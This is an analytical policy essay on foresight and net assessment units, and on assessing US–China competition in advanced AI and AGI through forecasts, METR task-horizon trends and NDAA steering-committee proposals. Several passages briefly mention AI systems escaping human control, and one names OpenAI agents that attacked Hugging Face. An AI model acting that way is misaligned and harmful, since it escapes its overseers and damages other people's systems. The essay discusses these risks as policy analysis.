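Singapore keeps its foresight unit, the Centre for Strategic Futures, near the top of government. The centre was set up in 2009 and later became part of the Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office. Its small staff works on emerging issues and national scenarios, trains officials from other ministries, and publishes some of its thinking in a series called *Foresight*. Its position gives it access to the officials who coordinate policy across ministries, but that access doesn't show that its work has changed any decisions. The governing party has not changed since the centre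 was founded, so its position has not been tested by such a change.

A separate budget line helps protect a unit from a larger office that would keep it but gradually spend its money on something else. The president must tell Congress each year how much money he is requesting for the testing office, so a cut is at least visible. But opponents can see the line too. Congress ended the Office of Technology Assessment by removing its separate appropriation.

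A foresight unit that relies on outside researchers, as the Office of Net Assessment did, also needs some protection for its contracts. The testing office lost its contractors within a week, while the cuts to its civil servants took months and several rounds of notices.

A fixed term for the head makes it harder to dismiss someone for an unwelcome finding. The testing director has no fixed term. The president can remove him at any time but must tell Congress why, which would embarrass a president only if his reasons were bad. This rule offered little protection in 2025 because the office had only an acting head, Raymond O'Toole, whom Hegseth replaced in the same memo that ordered the cuts. A president can avoid much of the law's protection by leaving a post empty.

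The head of GAO is in a much stronger position, serving a single 15-year term that the president cannot cut short. Noury reports that the White House budget director, Russ Vought, said in September 2025 that GAO "shouldn't exist", and told departments the following March that its views were "not binding". GAO still published its findings on the testing office three months later. However, GAO belongs to Congress, which probably protects it more than the length of its head's term does.

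A long fixed term also makes a poor director as hard to remove as a good one. Marshall led the Office of Net Assessment for 41 years without a fixed term, and defense secretaries who disliked his work could have dismissed him. For a unit that looks 20 years ahead, a term of six or seven years would keep the head in office past at least one presidential election without making the post a job for life.

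### Readers and publication

A unit with several readers can survive losing one. The testing office writes for Congress as well as the secretary, so it had defenders outside the Pentagon when Hegseth turned against it. But having more readers doesn't guarantee survival. Congress voted to defund the Office of Technology Assessment even though all of the office's projects answered requests from congressional committees, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*.

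Having more readers also reduces candour. A defense secretary might accept a paper that only he and his deputy will see, even if it concludes that American forces would lose a particular war. He would be much less willing to commission it if the senior members of four congressional committees also received copies. A reasonable compromise would be to name a small number of readers and let each of them ask for assessments. The unit would then have more than one source of work, though it would have to spend some time negotiating over subjects.

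Publication protects a unit from the charge that it produces nothing, which was a serious problem for the Office of Net Assessment. It also lets outsiders check the work and defend it. But leaders can later withdraw what they let a unit publish. By the end of July 2026, the testing office had removed its annual reports from its public website, so only people with a Pentagon access card could read them. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an official justified the removal by saying adversaries could use AI tools to assemble a detailed picture of American weaknesses from the reports.

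The concern is real, because facts that are harmless separately can reveal a good deal when combined. But most of these reports had been public for years, and any serious adversary would already have copies. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports, arguing that Congress had always intended the public to see an unclassified report. But the law only requires the director to send Congress a version free of restrictions on sharing, and does not mention a website.

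Publishing had a different drawback in Canada. Policy Horizons Canada, which grew out of a 1990s policy research group, worked for the whole government but was part of the federal department for employment and social development. It published most of its work. *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) ranked 35 events that might disrupt Canadian society and placed AI running out of control in the top ten. This gave AI more prominence than the British and American reports had, but a minister cannot tell from a ranking what to do.

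In January 2025 the unit published *Future Lives*, a scenario in which Canadians in 2040 found it very hard to move up in society, and some hunted or foraged for food. During that spring's election campaign the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, presented it as an official warning about where the government's policies were leading. The scenario was not a forecast, but a campaigning politician has little reason to say so. Canadian officials could reasonably conclude that their next scenario should be less striking. The episode shows that people noticed the work, but not that it changed a policy.

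### Finland's duty to reply

Leaders can ignore most foresight work without responding. Finland has gone further than most countries to make them respond. In 1993, its parliament asked the government to report on the long-term future once in each four-year term, and it set up a Committee for the Future to reply. The committee became permanent in 2000. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, studied the committee using parliamentary documents and 14 interviews, mostly with committee members and parliamentary officials.

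The committee has 17 members of parliament, four clerks and about €70,000 a year for research, less than half what the Office of Net Assessment paid for Stefan Halper's cheapest study. Its counterpart in the government is the prime minister. Members choose many of their own subjects and often work with academics and other outside experts. Between 2000 and 2018 the committee published 76 reports, on subjects from nanotechnology to local democracy.

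The government chooses a broad theme, such as an ageing population or the future of work, and publishes a report on it around the middle of the term. The committee hears dozens of experts and writes a reply of similar length. The reply can include resolutions, which become parliament's instructions to the government once the full chamber approves them. The government must then explain every year what it has done about each one. A resolution stays in force until the committee removes it, even if an election brings in a different government.

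The last rule addresses short tenures, because a minister who waits out an awkward finding leaves it to a successor who must still report on it. The annual reply also creates a record, so outsiders can see which findings a government accepted and which it neglected.

In practice, the resolutions are often too general to enforce, and a formal duty to reply to them can produce many replies with little substance. Many resolutions also spread responsibility over several ministries, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has carried them out. The committee tends to finish its reply at the end of the term, when the chamber has little time to debate a long report. The Committee for the Future (2011) itself recommended that governments publish earlier in the term to leave time for a proper debate.

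The Finnish government's 2009 foresight report on climate is the best example of an effect on policy. According to an assessment of the report by Wilenius, officials preparing it examined how the country could cut emissions by at least 80 per cent, and Finland set a long-term target for the first time. The government wrote the report itself, so the people doing the foresight had the authority to adopt its conclusion, whereas an independent unit would have had to persuade the government to do so.

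The committee's own influence is mostly indirect. Of the 82 formal statements it issued between 2000 and 2018, only one concerned legislation. Its supporters point instead to its former members, who include four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the time of the study. That is well above chance in Finland's 200-member parliament, but the committee may not have caused their success, since parties may send it politicians who are already promising. Spending four years discussing long-term problems may still lead a future prime minister to take them more seriously in office. Jyrki Katainen, one of the four, said that his time on the committee had significantly affected his later priorities.

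Koskimaa and Raunio say the committee has survived partly because it is harmless. It handles no bills or budgets and threatens no other committee, so nobody gains much by abolishing it, although parliament could do so by changing its own rules. They describe a dilemma that applies to foresight units generally. If the committee takes up divisive subjects, its members will split along party lines as they do elsewhere, but if it avoids such subjects, it will be safe and few people will notice it.

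### A link to the budget

A finding is harder to ignore if money depends on it. The testing office's findings affect funding, because the office must approve a weapon before full production and Congress uses its reports when deciding what to fund. This also gives the owners of failing programmes a reason to want a weaker office. A foresight unit with a formal role in the budget would face steady pressure to study programmes already under way, because the budget covers only the next few years.

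A more modest arrangement in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code might suit long-range work better. It requires the Pentagon to have a small independent cell, separate from its cost and programme analysts, whose head reports directly to the secretary or deputy secretary. At least once every two years, the cell must produce an alternative analysis of an important question, using different assumptions. This gives budget officials a second answer without the cell needing the power to veto weapons.

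However, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chooses the question. As a career officer, he will usually know which questions would embarrass his own service, and he could choose a safe one. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the unit's head pick every second question, but Congress still couldn't make the budget staff prefer the new assumptions to the old ones.

### What a defense ministry could copy

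A defense ministry would have trouble copying the main reason the Finnish committee has survived. An office that properly compares aircraft carriers with the missiles that could sink them will threaten somebody's budget. If it becomes too harmless for anyone to want it closed, it has probably stopped asking the questions that justify its existence.

Finnish ministers also have a strong reason to answer parliament's requests, because their government can fall if parliament loses confidence in it. A US defense secretary doesn't depend on Congress in that way, and the Pentagon missed the deadline for its report on the testing office without any immediate penalty. Congress can withhold money, but members are reluctant to hold up a defense budget over a report about a small office. Finland also has few enough politicians that a committee of 17 can teach a useful share of the country's future ministers.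 That wouldn't work in Congress, which has 535 members, most of whom will never run a department.

Singapore's experience applies better to defence bureaucracies in one respect, since its officials first tried scenario planning in the Ministry of Defence in the 1980s, before the Prime Minister's Office adopted it. The methods therefore suited a military organisation, though ideas spread more easily in a small country whose senior officials have worked together for years than in the Pentagon.

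The duty to reply would probably transfer best to defense offices, because it can work in secret. A law could require the secretary to answer each net assessment in writing within, say, 90 days, stating which findings he accepted and what he would do about them. The answer could be as highly classified as the assessment, with copies for the few legislators cleared to read it. The next secretary would inherit the file. A secretary who disliked writing answers could commission fewer assessments, so the law would also have to set a minimum number.

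## Can net assessment handle transformative AI?

An office with money, legal protection and a reader who must reply to its reports can still fail if its method doesn't suit its subject. Marshall and his colleagues developed net assessment for a contest between two governments that owned their weapons and replaced them slowly. Advanced AI belongs mostly to companies and changes within months.

RAND researchers made the best-known attempt to say what AGI would mean for defense. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes problems that Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd had set out in a paper a month earlier. A country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that left its enemy unable to strike back. Power might also shift more gradually as armed forces adopted AGI widely. AI systems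 might teach non-experts to build dangerous weapons, or act on their own outside human control. And the race to build AGI might start a war before anyone had built it.

A net assessor would know how to begin analysing the wonder weapon and the gradual shift in power, since both concern one country's position against another's, but amateur weapon-makers and uncontrolled AI systems have no rival government behind them. Mitre offered the five problems as a rubric for checking a defense strategy, so he did not assess whether the United States or China was better placed on any of them.

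### Companies as competitors

In the United States, a few companies hold the capability. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), names Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among the handful of firms that have produced most of the world's foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The Pentagon can't always use a model that an American company has built. In 2026, federal agencies were phasing out Anthropic's products on President Trump's orders, though the company remained one of the leading developers. An assessor therefore needs to record what American firms can build separately from what American forces can use.

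Chinese firms are probably closer to their government. A security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says Alibaba and Tencent work under significant state oversight and legal obligations. But Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, so some of China's capability is available to its rivals and criminals.

Net assessors have some practice analysing organisations like AI companies. Bracken taught them to study how organisations behave, and the Soviet missile design bureaus competed for money much as companies do. But an American AI company can, within the law, sell its software abroad and refuse orders from the Defense Department, while the bureaus had neither option with their own products and ministry.

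### What to count

The obvious things to count are computing power, models, talent and adoption. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a Chinese research academy's estimate that China has about 39 per cent of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31 per cent. An American assessor would want to know which chips the academy counted, because a large number of older chips may be useless for training the most advanced models.

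Stanford University's 2026 report on AI, as quoted by Futurism, found that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, and that the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025. It put private AI investment in 2025 at $258.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

A 21-fold difference in spending is hard to reconcile with a 2.7 per cent difference in performance. Marshall found this kind of puzzle useful in the Soviet budget. Chinese firms may be much more efficient, or may save money by learning from American models. Chinese state funding, which the investment figure leaves out, may be very large. American firms may be spending mostly on data centres that serve customers, which would not show up in a ranking of models. Or the ranking may no longer separate good models from better ones. How long an American lead would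 last depends on which explanation is right, and public data aren't enough to tell.

Other items are even harder to assess. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what a government would need to know to measure the American lead, including the quality of China's best chips, how many chips smugglers bring in, and whether Chinese developers could get advanced models through espionage. Testing a rival's models directly may not settle the question, because the rival can keep its best model private.

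Outsiders can sometimes work around this. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (2024) examined Zhousidun, a Chinese collection of images with important parts of American and allied destroyers labelled. The researchers trained their own image-recognition model on it to estimate how well a Chinese targeting system might work. They called for an "adaptive net assessment" that would use such replicas routinely. The idea is good for narrow military systems, where a leaked dataset reveals the purpose, but it would be much less useful for a general model, which costs far more to copy and has no single purpose to discover.

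Adoption may matter most. Mitre cites research on military innovation which found that the ability to adopt a technology usually matters more than inventing it. Krepinevich made a similar argument in 1992. Suppose an American company builds a model six months before its Chinese rival, but American forces take three years to put it into use and Chinese forces take two. Chinese forces would be using their model 30 months after the American one was built, six months before American forces were using theirs. Neither country publishes the data an assessor would need to replace these hypothetical figures with real ones.

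### A trend that outruns the study

METR, the research organisation that examined the Hugging Face attack, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that systems can complete. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models released about nine months apart. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

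METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, where the time horizon is how long a task takes a human expert if the model completes it about half the time. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. Those tasks are mostly in software, and commanders would not accept equipment that failed half the time. The figures are therefore evidence of rapid change in one kind of work, but much weaker evidence about logistics or intelligence analysis.

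The doubling time is disputed too. From 2019 to 2025, METR's horizon doubled about every seven months, but METR's January table gave only 89 days for the period since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found 4.2 months, using a stricter horizon that requires models to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Seven and four months are therefore reasonable doubling times to compare.

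Six years passed between the last two editions of *Global Strategic Trends*. That is enough time for about 10.3 doublings at seven months each, or 18 at four months each. The growth factor is 2 raised to the number of doublings.

| Time between assessments | Doublings at 7 months | Growth | Doublings at 4 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.4 | 1.3 times | 0.75 | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 3 | 8 times |
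| 4 years (*Global Trends*) | 6.9 | 116 times | 12 | 4,096 times |
| 6 years (*Global Strategic Trends*) | 10.3 | about 1,250 times | 18 | 262,144 times |

If a system could do one-hour tasks when the first edition came out, then six years later it could do tasks of about 1,250 hours at the slower rate, or more than seven months of a person's working time. At the faster rate, it could do tasks of 131 working years, which is longer than any task people assign. These figures are illustrative and aren't a forecast. Exponential trends usually slow down at some point, and limits on money, electricity or the supply of chips may slow this one. But an assessor can't tell in advance when that will happen, and a modest disagreement about the rate produces a 210-fold difference in the result.

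### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares several forecasting methods and finds that the forecasts from all of them have moved towards earlier dates. Two sets of forecasts from the summer of 2026 update this comparison. The first is the user estimates in the 26 July question list from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The second is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with unusually good records on earlier questions.

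| Who | What they expect | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI company leaders, cited by Sarma and colleagues | AGI | One to four years from early 2026 |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
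| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023, cited by Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Other respondents in the same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Some of the spread comes from definitions. The clearest example is the 2023 survey, whose median dates for two similar-sounding milestones are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues report that wording alone can move an answer by 10 to 15 years, but that people with similar training in the same organisation still disagree when they use the same definition and data.

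The company leaders know things that outsiders don't, but they also raise money on the promise of AGI. As for the slower forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute said in another 2026 report that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

A long-range office can start work without deciding which forecasters are right. The institute's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Half of that probability covers the years up to 2050, so even this slow forecast implies roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by then, though the true figure could differ because medians from different questions don't combine exactly. An assessor who looks thirty years ahead and leaves out AGI is ignoring something that the slower forecasters consider almost as likely as not.

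### What Chinese leaders want

Mitre warned that governments' beliefs about whether AGI is feasible, and whether being first would give an advantage, could come to matter as much as the technology itself. Net assessors have always tried to see the balance as the rival sees it, but American specialists disagree about whether China is trying to build AGI.

SCSP (2025) judged in January that American firms were ahead on technical performance but that the Chinese system was better organised to pursue AGI in terms of ambition, adoption and infrastructure. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He described a broad effort that runs from chips to practical applications. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers four interpretations of Chinese behaviour and concludes that it is a "messy and still-developing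 mix" of all four, with AGI becoming a higher priority for Beijing.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further than Chan. It argues that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were racing, at least in public, and quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says "US-associated actors" created almost all of the race narrative. Some of these actors had a financial interest in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes companies that promoted the idea in Washington while winning defense contracts, including Scale, which received a $249 million deal in 2022.

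China still appears to take military AI seriously. Qi (2026), writing from Peking University in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, says both countries see AI as a key factor in the future balance of military power. A government can want better drones and command systems without wanting AGI.

Marshall's staff would have read Chinese journals and tracked where money was spent. That still works for industrial and military policy, but less well for AGI, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its owners are training there, and a company could change what it trains without altering the building. Mistakes about a rival's aims can also become self-fulfilling. If American officials wrongly conclude that China is racing and speed up in response, Chinese officials will see the United States racing and have a reason to do the same.

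### Dangers that both rivals share

In a talk published as *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, distinguished the familiar competition with China from a second race, towards AGI or superintelligence, which he called "alien to our strategic thinking" because it is not one nation against another. Some American officials take the danger of this second race seriously. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey about losing control of AI in which nearly half the respondents had served or were still serving in the Defense Department. Their answers show concern but are not a reliable estimate of the risk, since nobody has a track record on such a question.

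A method that compares two sides can miss such a danger, because a risk that affects both equally cancels out. RAND's newsletter *Policy Currents* describes a study that treats the pursuit of AGI as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In the invented example below, a country that builds AGI first gains 10 and the other loses 10. Each country that races also adds an expected loss of 6 to both, from accidents or systems that escape control. The American result comes first in each cell.

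| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows down** | 0, 0 | −16, +4 |
| **US races** | +4, −16 | −12, −12 |

The United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each loses 12. A strict comparison of the two countries would show the same balance if both had slowed down, because the difference between them is zero in either case.

The size of the shared danger also determines which game the countries are playing. If each racer added an expected loss of 12 instead of 6, a country that raced alone would lose 2, and slowing down would be the better choice whatever the other did. An assessor can't say whether the United States should fear or welcome Chinese restraint without first estimating how dangerous the technology is, which is a technical question outside the traditional method.

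CNAS (2026) introduces a report by Daniel Remler that proposes measuring the absolute risks of Chinese AI, whatever the size of the American lead. These measurements could accompany a net assessment, so that readers see the gap between the rivals as well as what both stand to lose. But Remler's subject is a Chinese threat to the United States. For this purpose, the measurements would also have to cover American systems, including the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

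### A skeleton assessment

The page below applies the traditional steps of net assessment to US–China competition in advanced AI from 2026 to 2046, using only public information. The row on scale draws on Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which argues that only a coalition could match the size of China's protected market and production capacity.

| Item | United States | China | Can public data fill it? |
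|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the capability | A few private firms, some in dispute with the government | Firms under closer state oversight | Yes |
| Best released models | Ahead by 2.7% in March 2026 | Close behind | Yes, but not for secret models |
| Computing capacity | 31% of world total | 39% | Partly, one Chinese estimate |
| Advanced chips | Better technology | Output, quality and smuggled stock uncertain | Mostly not |
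| Private investment, 2025 | $258.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Yes, but not state funding |
| Research and talent | Top destination for leading researchers, more influential papers | More papers, more applied | Partly |
| Scale of market and production | Needs allies to match China | Very large | Partly |
| Use by armed forces | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Leaders' aims | "Winning the AI Race", an official plan | Wide use of AI, with AGI rising in priority | Partly, disputed |
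| Loss of control | Several incidents disclosed in 2026 | Unclear | Partly for the US |
| Trend | Task length doubling every few months | Unclear how far behind | Partly |

*Diagnosis.* The United States has better laboratories and far more private money. Its main problem is that a lead of a few months in models could disappear while the military spends years adopting them. China has a larger industrial base in which to use AI, and its officials seem to care more about using it than about reaching AGI, but access to advanced chips is its main problem. Both countries would suffer if either lost control of a powerful system, so they have a reason to exchange information about accidents. The direction of the overall balance is uncertain.

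The diagnosis is consistent with that of SCSP, which scored both the current balance and its direction as "contested", with moderate confidence. An office with access to intelligence might fill in the rows on chips and China's armed forces. It would have more trouble with Chinese leaders' aims, which they may not have settled, and the risk of losing control, which nobody knows how to measure.

### Where the method helps and where it misleads

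Even this thin page raises better questions than a ranking of models does. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, argues that the two countries are taking different paths to AI leadership, so the idea of a single finish line is misleading. Net assessors look for such asymmetries. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, China could become much more productive by putting AI into its leading industries, even if its best models and chips lag. A comparison of laboratories alone would leave out those gains.

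The method also suits uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive. CNAS assumes that AGI is imminent or exists, then asks how a government would turn it into wealth, military strength or influence, and what might stop it. The report finds that having AGI would not automatically bring dominance, and that converting it into power could sometimes be unworkable. Marshall asked the same kind of question about Soviet factories. The Office of Net Assessment had begun to study the subject by 2021. A paper published that year on AI and national power from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2021), acknowledged an early summer study by the office.

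Critics worry most about net assessment's focus on rivalry, since an analyst asked to compare the United States with China will tend to see AI as something to win. The CNAS report recommends preparing to steal AGI technology if China gets it first. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, it also discusses missile strikes on Chinese data centres. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, called the strikes the most dangerous option. He also recommended talks with China, though a busy official may remember only the strikes.

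In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Mitre said that a crash programme to build AGI might provoke China to race, while a moratorium might let China get ahead. He warned against concentrating on any one of the five problems. Frelinger and Mueller try to avoid the choice between a crash programme and a moratorium in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They draw on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War and propose making the American AI industry more resilient, so that the country could survive a rival's reaching AGI first and would have less reason to rush. Their strategy depends on the first-mover advantage being survivable, which it may not be if Mitre's wonder weapon is possible.

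### Repairs

Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and want monitoring closer to the way financial firms follow markets. An office of a dozen people that monitored everything this way would soon have no time to study 2046. It could instead update the figures on models and computing power every three months, and review slower-changing matters, such as military adoption and Chinese politics, every year or two. Even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of only 1.7 between quarterly updates, a change readers can absorb.

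AI could speed up the writing too. Large language models drafted most of the RAND report on forecasts, under human direction and checking. The report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, yet the models that drafted it came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An assessment office that used such models would have to decide whether to trust them to help assess the companies that made them.

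Explicit probabilities would make it possible to check forecasts later, as the British scale of 2007 did. Probabilities conditional on policy choices would help more. An official learns little from a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, but could use an estimate of how far tighter chip controls would delay a Chinese system and speed up Chinese chip-making.

A *trigger* is an event chosen in advance that obliges the office to reassess. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems that can complete software projects of several weeks without help, and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. Both may be close. For the first, two working weeks are 80 hours, five times the 16 hours that METR reported in May 2026. Reaching 80 hours would take 2.3 more doublings, or about nine months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower, if the trend continues.

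The second trigger shows why an office must define its terms beforehand. In September 2026 Anthropic said, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and leading work under human supervision may not count as substantially automating it. If the office does not define the term, the companies will in effect decide when the government has to reconsider.

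Triggers also need someone to respond to them, and RAND's *Day After AGI* war games give officials practice. In each game, players face a crisis that is also a sign of how AI may develop, and discuss its implications with a simulated national security adviser (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, in *Infinite Potential*). Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025, in *Infinite Potential*) report on four runs of a different scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which the danger comes from the AI systems themselves, the kind of problem that a comparison of rivals leaves out.

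Because of mirror-imaging, such games reveal more about the American players than about China, but that could be useful. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI claims to have run hundreds of simulations, enough for a proper experiment. Its staff could give two sets of officials the same crisis, tell only one set that China was racing to build AGI, and compare their recommendations. A large difference would show that a net assessment's opening description of the rivalry strongly affects the decisions that follow.

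## Which bodies could carry the analysis of AGI

Quarterly updates, triggers and war games need an office to run them and an official who wants the results. Several American and British bodies could do part of the analysis of AGI, but none has everything the work requires.

### What the work requires

Analysts would need to test models before companies release them, because laboratories use their newest systems internally first. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, an analyst whose models are eight months behind the laboratories' will underestimate that length by a factor of four. Analysts would also need company data, such as how much AI research the models do. Outsiders now depend on figures like the 26 per cent that Anthropic calculated itself.

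The office would need technical staff who can run such tests and judge whether a high score reflects real ability. It would also need secret intelligence on China's chips, models and military use of AI, and candid data on its own country's forces.

Freedom to report unwelcome findings is especially important for AGI, because almost any clear finding will displease somebody powerful. A government that wants AGI quickly would not welcome a report that it is near and hard to control, nor would companies that raise money on AGI welcome a report that it is decades away. Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*), where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. An official who works for him would find it hard to report the opposite.

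The office would also have to update its findings every few months, and its reader would need the power to change a budget, a war plan or a rule for AI companies.

Some of these requirements conflict. Companies that share models voluntarily can stop if the office uses what it learns to argue for stricter rules. Working with secret intelligence limits the office to people with security clearances, which excludes many of the best AI researchers, at least at first. An official powerful enough to act on the office's reports can usually also close the office.

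### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has already assigned AGI to one Pentagon body. In July 2025 a Senate bill (Rounds, 2025) proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that House and Senate negotiators had put a similar committee, with "Artificial Intelligence Futures" in its name, into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The act became law on 18 December 2025.

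*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, sets out the committee's duties. The secretary of defense had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Its members must forecast "across multiple time horizons" how AI models, chips and other technologies could lead to AGI, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and how to defend against their use of it. They must also write a policy for adopting and controlling such systems, and study how AI would affect commanders.

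The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, so its leaders have the power to act on its findings. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report and publish the unclassified part by 31 January 2027. That would give outsiders a recent official judgment they can check, which the Office of Net Assessment has rarely provided.

The membership is less suited to independent analysis. Seven of the 13 officials named in the law are serving officers, including the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. An admiral whose service is buying crewed warships could therefore try to block a finding that AI will make them obsolete. The law does not name the under secretary for policy, who helps write defense strategy, or anyone from the Office of Net Assessment, though the secretary can add representatives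 of other offices.

Section 1535 also leaves AGI undefined, so members could sign the same forecast without noticing that they meant different things by it.

Basumallik and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public evidence by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or that it had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that neither happened. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days.

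The committee has no staff or budget of its own. It must meet at least once every three months, and Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Four two-hour meetings would give its members 80 minutes for each of their six duties. The members' subordinates would probably write the report, and might leave out whatever the members disagreed about.

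The members must also report before the Pentagon has a standard way of testing AI. Another section of the act requires a framework for assessing the models the department uses, but it isn't due until June 2027. The first assessments of major systems are due in January 2028, the day after the steering committee expires. Unless Congress extends the committee, nobody will have a legal duty to update its forecast after 2027.

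### The AGI proposals of 2026

With Honor Action (2026), a group that promotes bipartisan national security laws, asked senators in March 2026 to put two AGI measures into the defense bill for fiscal 2027. One would add AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military, and the other would add preparation for AGI to the duties of the chief digital and AI officer.

The China report is a sensible place for part of the analysis because it comes out every year and Congress already expects it. But it describes developments in China, mainly over the previous year. It could report that Chinese forces were using a new model, for example, without showing whether American forces were adopting AI faster. The proposal did call for the report to cover the implications for competition with the United States, which would take it some way towards a net assessment.

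The second measure was much longer when it reached the House. In June, Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief digital and AI officer. The initiative would include a permanent cell to monitor Chinese and other foreign progress towards AGI and write a classified assessment at least once a year.

The amendment addresses several of the requirements. At least half of the technical staff would need a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. Staff would spend at least 90 days at a time in leading AI laboratories to keep their knowledge current. The CIA and other agencies would give the cell timely access to secret reporting. Other staff would run war games and plan responses to a crisis.

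Harrigan also defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains. His examples include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion and self-improvement. This definition suits a defense ministry because it emphasises what a system could do to an enemy more than whether it could replace civilian workers. The office would also have to define several tiers of AGI, so that it could report progress without waiting for a system to cross one disputed threshold.

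The amendment's main weakness is that it puts the cell under the chief digital and AI officer, whose job is to get AI into use. An analyst there who found a system unreliable would be criticising the boss's work. The officer would also have to assess whether the department should build AGI in a secret project of its own, and would have an interest in the answer because the same office might end up running the project.

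Neither measure had become law by mid-November. The Senate failed to open debate on its version of the defense bill on 14 July, and the House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 17 November, after elections that will give Democrats control of both chambers, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

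It is unclear whether either proposal is still in the bill. MeriTalk lists a programme for reporting AI incidents among the House bill's technology provisions but does not mention Harrigan's initiative, though the list is only a selection. The Senate Armed Services Committee says in a summary that its version would extend the China report to January 2032, but that item does not mention AGI. Congress may therefore extend the report without changing its contents.

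### The Super Intelligence Force

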